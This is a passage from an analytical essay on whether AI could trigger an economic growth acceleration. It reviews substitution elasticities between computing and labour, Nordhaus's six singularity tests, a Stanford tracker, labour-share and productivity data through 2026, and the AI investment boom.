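Dewan and Min's prediction that IT's share would grow held for a few years and then failed. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Although firms use far more computing than in 2000, its price has fallen enough to reduce its share of income. Jones reads this as a sign of weak links.

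The fall in computers' share from 4.3 percent in 2000 to 3.0 percent in 2023 suggests a σ below 1, but much closer to 1 than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use between tasks. If effective computing grew 10 percent a year relative to other inputs over that period, the share rule implies a σ of about 0.85. With growth of 20 percent a year, σ is about 0.92. A σ of 0.3 would have reduced computers' share to about 0.03 percent even at the slower rate. Jones and Tonetti's model can account for the difference, because computers kept taking over new tasks and this held up their share. At a σ of 0.92, unlimited computing would raise output by about 40 percent, compared with about 1 percent under the French estimate.

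The series has limits as evidence about AI. Jones and Tonetti's chart refers to both computers and information technology, so it is unclear whether it counts software. The data come from a 2024 Bureau of Labor Statistics release, so they cannot show the effect of data centres built since then. Firms that buy AI as an online service record it as a purchased service rather than as their own capital, so the spread of AI would show up mostly in the accounts of the companies that supply it.

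AI investment could reverse the decline quite easily. To return to 4.3 percent, computer income would have to rise by 1.3 percent of business output. In 2020, ICT equipment in the European data had to earn about 24 percent of its value to cover depreciation, falling prices and a normal return. At that rate, the extra income would require additional equipment worth a little over 5 percent of a year's output. If the stock of computers grew by 2 percent of output a year, after allowing for wear and tear, this would take less than three years.

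Such a reversal would not by itself show that σ is above 1. Nobody directly observes what a firm's computers earn. Jerbashian, for example, calculates it from the value of the equipment, its depreciation, the change in its price and a single rate of return for all types of capital, which is set so that total capital income equals all income that does not go to labour. With a method like this, a burst of investment raises the calculated share before anyone knows whether the equipment will pay for itself. If σ is below 1, the share would also rise if chips became scarce and expensive. A rise would be evidence of easy substitution only if computing was getting cheaper relative to other inputs at the same time.

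Software's share of the capital stock has risen while the income share of computers has fallen, and European data show how both can happen together. Between 1996 and 2020, the price of ICT equipment fell 4.6 percent a year relative to other prices, and its income share fell from 1.2 to 0.8 percent. The relative price of intellectual property, the other kind of information capital, fell only 0.3 percent a year, and its income share rose from 3.6 to 5.1 percent.

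This looks like the Baumol effect within information capital. Jerbashian finds that ICT equipment and IP are complements, since a computer is of little use without programs. As hardware got cheaper, a growing share of spending went to software, much of which programmers still had to write by hand. But Aum and Shin find that software and ICT equipment were substitutes in Korea, so this explanation would be wrong for at least one country.

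AI that writes code will make software much cheaper, which will help to settle the question. If σ between software and labour is 1.6, as in Korea, software's share of income should rise as its price falls. If σ is closer to the French value, software's share should shrink, as hardware's did.

### Whether past estimates apply to AI

Substitution usually takes time. A factory designed for 50 workers needs about 50 workers until its owner rebuilds it, however cheap robots become. σ measured over a year or two is therefore lower than σ measured over decades. Lashkari and colleagues allow for delays in adjusting hardware and other capital but assume that firms can adjust software immediately. If firms need years to reorganise around new software, the estimate of 0.28 is too low for the long run. The wage differences between French regions may have lasted long enough for the estimate to include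 some of this slower adjustment.

σ can also change as technology changes. In Nordhaus's estimates with a technology trend, σ between capital and labour is 0.48 before 1965 and 0.83 afterwards. That is the direction one would expect if machines are becoming more versatile, but given the errors in both figures, the difference is only suggestive. Other evidence points to a decline. σ for information equipment fell in each of the three periods in Nordhaus's asset table, and the σ for all capital that Jerbashian's model implies rose until 2008 and then fell. So the past offers no clear trend to project forward.

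A more basic limitation is that these studies mostly measure how firms responded when machines that could do only a few kinds of tasks got cheaper. Dewan and Min's data end in 1992, the French data in 2007 and the European data in 2020, before businesses used AI systems that write and converse. If AI learns to do tasks that only people could do before, firms can replace workers in ways that were previously impossible at any price. The estimates reflect only the automation that happened during the years they cover, so they would be too low if AI automates tasks faster.

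*Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?* (Narayanan and Pace, 2025) builds this idea into a model in which σ between AI and human work rises with AI's capability. Customers in the model choose between an AI product and a human one. The table uses the model's formula to calculate AI's share of spending at two prices.

| Price of AI relative to human work | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 |
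|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 24% | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| One hundredth | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Low prices alone can let AI take over a market only if σ is above 1. A small revenue share for AI today would therefore be weak evidence of what its share would be if σ rose.

Narayanan and Pace assume that σ rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective computing power. They suggest that σ might rise by 0.05 for each unit of that logarithm, which might grow by about 1 a year. Starting from zero, σ would then reach 1 after 20 years and 2 after 40. If the logarithm grew twice as fast, both times would halve. They add that faster growth is possible because their rate leaves out better hardware and larger investment.

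The weak point is the 0.05, which comes from research on how quickly language models' prediction errors shrink as computing power increases. That research doesn't connect prediction errors to how readily an employer or customer would accept AI in place of a person. The weak-link models suggest that the connection could be very uneven. A system that improves steadily at nine of a job's ten tasks may still need a person for the tenth, so σ between AI and that worker can stay low for years. If the system then learns the tenth task, σ could rise abruptly, without an earlier gradual increase that economists could measure.

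## Whether national statistics show an approaching acceleration

If machines can suddenly learn a job's last task, estimates of σ from past data give little warning of an acceleration. National statistics might give more, because information capital cannot take over production without changing several things that governments already measure. Nordhaus proposed six tests based on such measurements and applied them to American data up to about 2015. His figures here come from the 2017 revision.

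### The six tests

The tests follow from his growth model when σ is above 1. In that case, productivity growth speeds up, capital's share of income rises at labour's expense, information capital makes up more of the capital stock, and effective capital grows faster than output. The sixth test is whether official statistics have missed some progress.

| Sign of acceleration | What Nordhaus found | His verdict |
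|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above 1 | Near 1, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative |
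| Information capital a rising share of all capital | 4.6% in 1960, 9.1% in 1990, 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
| Hidden gains appearing in industries outside information technology (IT) | No general acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative |

Nordhaus then extended the two positive trends to 80 percent, the capital share at which growth in his simulation passes 20 percent a year. At the pace since 2000, capital's share of income would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital's share of the capital stock grew about 1.5 percent a year between 1960 and 2012, and at that rate it would reach 80 percent around 2150. The second projection is weaker, because the 80 percent in the simulation is a share of income. Also, all of the increase in information capital's share since 1990 came from software, research and other intellectual property, while information-processing equipment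 shrank from 4.5 to 3.7 percent of the capital stock.

In Nordhaus's own model, an accelerating economy could fail the capital-output test. When σ is above 1, output eventually becomes proportional to effective capital, so the ratio of effective capital to output rises for a while and then levels off. The number of machines per unit of output falls, because each machine produces more every year.

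### A tracker built on the same list

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of the six tests and updates them every month. It omits the capital-output ratio because it is unclear which way the ratio should move, and σ and unmeasured productivity because nobody publishes timely estimates of them. It adds measures of output, interest rates, energy use and automation along supply chains, bringing the total to 12 indicators.

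For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates how far the indicator could have drifted by chance if the trend had stopped in 2010. If the indicator's average over the latest year is above 80 percent of the simulated values, the lab counts it as mild evidence of a transformation, and if it is above 95 percent, as strong evidence. The lab counts an average in the bottom 20 percent as contradictory evidence.

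| Evidence as of July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; capital's share along the supply chain for electronics, and for whichever sector has the highest |
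| Contradictory | None |

If nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone would put two or three of the 12 indicators in the top two categories. Six are there, but the indicators are related to one another, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The method also counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. A share that had risen 0.3 percentage points a year since the 1990s would now be almost five points above its 2010 level even without AI. The lab describes both of its strong readings as continuations of historical upward trends. It chose to count such trends because a long, slow replacement of labour by capital would look like one, but a continuing trend is not enough to show that AI is responsible.

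The supply-chain indicators are the most useful addition. They measure how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital rather than to the people who worked on it or its parts. Suppose a $100 server contains $60 worth of parts, and its maker pays $20 to workers and keeps $20. If half of the money spent on parts also goes to owners of capital, capital's share is 50 percent. At 100 percent, machines would be making machines without human labour, which is the condition for the fastest growth in the models of self-copying industry. For electronics, capital's share is flat or falling slightly.

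The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. In an earlier version of its tracker, which rated interest rates as neutral, Trammell commented that the macroeconomic data still contained little evidence of a rapid wave of automation.

### Capital's rising share

American workers received 63.9 percent of nonfarm business output in early 2000, according to figures in Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. By the third quarter of 2026 their share had fallen to 53.0 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the official release cited in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The remaining share therefore rose from 36.1 to 47.0 percent, or about 0.4 percentage points a year. At that pace it would reach 80 percent in about 80 more years, so eleven years of new data, including the whole period of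 generative AI so far, have barely changed Nordhaus's date of 2100.

The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) describes a sharp fall in labour's share of income from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, a stable decade after the Great Recession, and another fall across many industries since the pandemic. The earlier fall had nothing to do with generative AI, and the latest one began before businesses used it much.

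Income that does not go to workers can also be profit from charging more than cost, rather than a return on machines. Nordhaus's test assumes competition, under which an input's share of income equals its importance in production. Suppose labour makes up 60 percent of a firm's costs and capital 40 percent. Workers get 60 percent of the firm's income if it sells at cost, but 54.5 percent if it charges 10 percent more, even though it uses the same people and machines.

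Domestic corporate profits reached a record 13.2 percent of domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, up from 9 percent in the year before the pandemic, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. The article quotes an investment strategist who expects competition to make such profits harder to sustain at technology companies like Nvidia. The Boston Fed study finds that technology explains part of the recent fall in labour's share, with less evidence that market power grew on its own, but technology may have created some of the market power. So this test is still positive, as it was in 2017, but it is weak evidence that σ is above 1.

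### The disputed rise in productivity

Early in 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American labour productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025, and took this as a sign that AI was starting to raise productivity. He has a reputation at stake, having made a $400 bet with the economist Robert Gordon, a well-known pessimist, on how fast productivity will grow this decade (Marketplace, *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, 2025).

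Revised data partly support him. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the spring of 2024 to the autumn of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity (BLS 2026). The revision and growth in the last quarter of 2025 raised average productivity growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, well above the 1.5 percent average of 2007 to 2019.

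Productivity growth has not kept rising. Nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, slightly below the average since 2019 (BLS, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). The Tribune reports an annual rate of 3.6 percent for the third quarter alone, but single-quarter figures are unreliable. The same BLS release revised the second-quarter figure from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. So far the data fit a move to a somewhat higher growth rate, not a steady acceleration.

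The timing also makes AI an unlikely main cause. Marketplace reported productivity growth of 2.7 percent for 2024, when few firms used AI intensively. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors older than the spread of generative AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also says that the gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

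AI could already be raising productivity by too little to detect in national statistics. Goldman Sachs found productivity gains of around 30 percent in two specific uses of AI but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). These findings are compatible. If the work that gains 30 percent accounts for 2 percent of all costs, total productivity rises by about half a percent. Spread over three years, that adds less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, while an ordinary revision recently changed one quarter's figure by 0.7 points.

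### What the investment boom implies

Investment has changed far more than productivity since Nordhaus ran his tests. Combined capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Forecasts, mostly from the companies themselves, put it at $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. The 2026 figure equals 2.4 percent of American GDP, although part of the money is spent abroad. By comparison, investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s.

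Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI would have to be for this spending to break even. In their model, a firm buys equipment until the last unit earns just enough to cover its wear and tear and the return investors require. The capital a firm wants is then proportional to its productivity, so firms that want m times as much capital must believe that productivity has risen m-fold.

They assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year, so the $155 billion spent in 2022 would have maintained a stock of $620 billion. Expanding that stock m-fold takes $620 billion × (m − 1). Firms also have to replace $155 billion of equipment in the year they expand and m times as much in each of the next three years. Setting the total equal to the $2,452 billion of actual and expected spending from 2024 to 2027 gives

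155 + 620·(m − 1) + 3·155·m = 2,452, so m ≈ 2.7.

The spending therefore makes sense only if firms believe that AI-sector productivity has risen about 2.7-fold. The figure ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Three quarters of the spending is forecast for 2026 and 2027, so the estimate would fall if companies cut their plans.

To project GDP, Wachter and Wachter suppose that another jump of the same size has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each of 2029 and 2030. The chance of no further jump is then 25 percent, of one 50 percent, and of two 25 percent. Total extra growth by 2030 ranges from 5 percentage points with no further jump to 58 with two. Spread evenly over five years, 58 points would be about 10 points a year. If nearly all of it came in the last two years, growth would briefly pass Nordhaus's threshold.

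High investment shows what firms expect, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, like the one in fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Each company in a winner-take-all race may also build enough capacity to serve customers that only one of them can win.

In going from investment to GDP, the model also assumes much of the answer about substitution. It adds AI output to all other output as if they were the same good, so it treats them as perfect substitutes. If they were complements, AI services would lose value as they became plentiful, and the same rise in productivity would add much less to GDP. Wachter and Wachter allow for this only indirectly, through the chance that no further jump arrives, which they assume is 50 percent because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty.

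The Stanford lab treats rising real interest rates as a sign of acceleration, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. But in Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-run growth of about 7 percent a year raises the risk-free rate by only about half a percentage point. The growth is so uncertain that people also want safe assets, which holds the rate down. Low rates would therefore not rule out an acceleration, and a small rise would be little evidence either way.

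Building data centres raises GDP immediately, whether or not the centres earn a profit. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 percent growth in American GDP over the year to the end of 2025. In a July 2026 Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen find that computers and software contributed the most, but that equipment imports offset much of the gain in some quarters.

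Some of the extra spending also reflects higher prices. Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips and other data-centre inputs have become more expensive. The Stanford tracker values equipment at current prices, so higher chip prices alone raise information equipment's share of the total. The lab's mild evidence from equipment is therefore hard to interpret until chip prices fall again.

### Whether the statistics miss the gains

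Official figures could understate an acceleration that is already happening. Highfill and Samuels point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026) that the American national accounts have no line for AI, so economists have to estimate its effect indirectly.

Nordhaus's sixth test relies on the fact that businesses buy most IT. If statisticians underestimate how fast the IT that airlines use is improving, they underestimate the airlines' inputs, and the unmeasured improvement appears as TFP growth in air transport. Suppose IT makes up 4 percent of an airline's costs and improves 20 percentage points a year faster than the statistics record. The airline's measured TFP growth will then be 0.8 percentage points too high. If such errors were widespread, they would make TFP growth appear to rise across many industries that use IT.

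Nordhaus did not find a widespread acceleration across industries. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew faster in 2000–2014 than in 1987–2000 in only 14 of the 34 industry groups he lists. Five of those 14 were the information sector or parts of it, such as data processing and broadcasting. In computers and electronics, the only industry with very rapid growth, TFP growth fell from 11.0 to 4.5 percent a year. Comparing industries in this way is good at detecting errors in measuring what businesses buy, but it cannot detect benefits that reach consumers directly, such as free services.

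In something close to an update for AI, Soto and colleagues sort industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect, and compare the groups' labour productivity. Productivity grows fastest in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly consistent over time. If AI were producing large hidden gains in the businesses that use it, growth in the most exposed group should be speeding up relative to the other two.

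This comparison is weaker than the original. Nordhaus noted that his check works best where output is easy to measure, as with steel or corn, but AI is most useful in services, where output is hard to measure. Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft contracts in half the time and halves its price. If statisticians judge output by revenue and overlook the price cut, they record half the output from half the hours and miss the doubling of productivity. The stable trends in exposed industries are therefore evidence against a large acceleration, but a moderate one could be missing from the data.

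### The delay while firms reorganise

New technologies also take time to affect productivity. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise productivity but note that economies have historically been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American executives and found that AI adoption is already widespread but shallow. The executives reported productivity gains, but the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived.

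Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call one result of this delay the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a new technology have to redesign procedures and retrain people. Statisticians count the hours this takes as input but don't count the new procedures as output, so measured productivity is too low. If the share of working time spent on reorganising rises from zero to 2 percent over four years, measured growth is about half a percentage point a year too low. When the reorganising ends, workers return to producing ordinary output, and measured growth is too high for a while.

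The J-curve makes weak productivity figures less discouraging, but it is also a reason for caution about strong ones. A burst of growth in the late 2020s could reflect work that firms did years earlier, in which case it would fade. The theory is also hard to refute in the short run, because the early figures look the same whether a technology is failing or merely late.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that how quickly AI has effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. If they are right, AI can improve rapidly for years before the national accounts show much effect, and the eventual rise will be gradual. The argument is strongest for existing firms, which have habits, contracts and staff to change. New firms that start out with AI need to reorganise much less, and could spread its effects faster by taking customers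 from old ones.

### Whether slow trends can warn of a fast change

Nordhaus expects plenty of warning, and his model supports this. Once acceleration is under way in the model, growth doubles every seven years. At that rate, growth that started at 2 percent would take 23 years to reach 20 percent. The early stages would still be hard to recognise, because after three years growth would be 2.7 percent, the same as the figure first reported for 2024.

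In other models, there would be less warning in the statistics. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the paths to an explosion and a slowdown look alike until people do only a few tasks. Until then, economists who extended the trends in capital's share or the capital stock would see nothing unusual. Using such trends to forecast that an acceleration is a century away therefore assumes that machines will keep replacing people as they have before.

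The economist Robin Hanson finds it odd that growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates without faster innovation. The tests are designed to detect signs of that particular mechanism, so if growth accelerated for another reason, the economy could fail most of them until shortly before the acceleration began.

In Hanson's 2001 growth model, machines at first do only the jobs in which computers have the greatest advantage, which makes human workers more productive and raises wages. As computers get cheaper, they take over most jobs, wages fall about as fast as computer prices, and growth rises tenfold or more. In data from the first phase, machines and workers would look like complements, and Nordhaus's tests would be mostly negative. Negative results therefore rule out only a gradual acceleration that has already begun, though this does not make a sudden change likely.

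### Telling an acceleration from an investment boom

An ordinary investment boom can raise GDP growth, profits, electricity use and information capital's share of the capital stock for several years, so none of these measures is enough by itself to identify an acceleration. The measures in the table would differ between an ordinary boom and an acceleration.

| Reading | Investment boom | Acceleration |
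|---|---|---|
| Computing's share of income | Rises while chips are scarce, then falls with their price | Rises while computing gets cheaper |
| Productivity in industries that use AI | Keeps to its earlier trend | Pulls away from other industries |
| Productivity growth in the whole economy | Rises for a few years, then falls back | Keeps rising after investment levels off |
| Capital's share along the supply chain for electronics | Changes little | Rises towards 100% |
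| Spending on data centres | Depends on investors' expectations | Customers' payments cover it |

Soto and colleagues write that possible signs of a shift include a widening productivity gap between more and less exposed industries, productivity gains that follow capital spending, and a lasting change in the job market for exposed workers. They conclude that the evidence up to July 2026 fits a phase of building, not a broad replacement of workers. The flat supply-chain measure for electronics and the steady productivity growth since 2019 are also consistent with that conclusion.

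It should become clear fairly soon whether customers will pay for all the new equipment, because it wears out quickly. At the 25 percent rate of wear that Wachter and Wachter assume, less than a quarter of today's equipment would be left after five years without new purchases. Firms will have to keep spending just to maintain this equipment, and if the revenue does not arrive, information capital's share of the total capital stock will start to fall within a few years.
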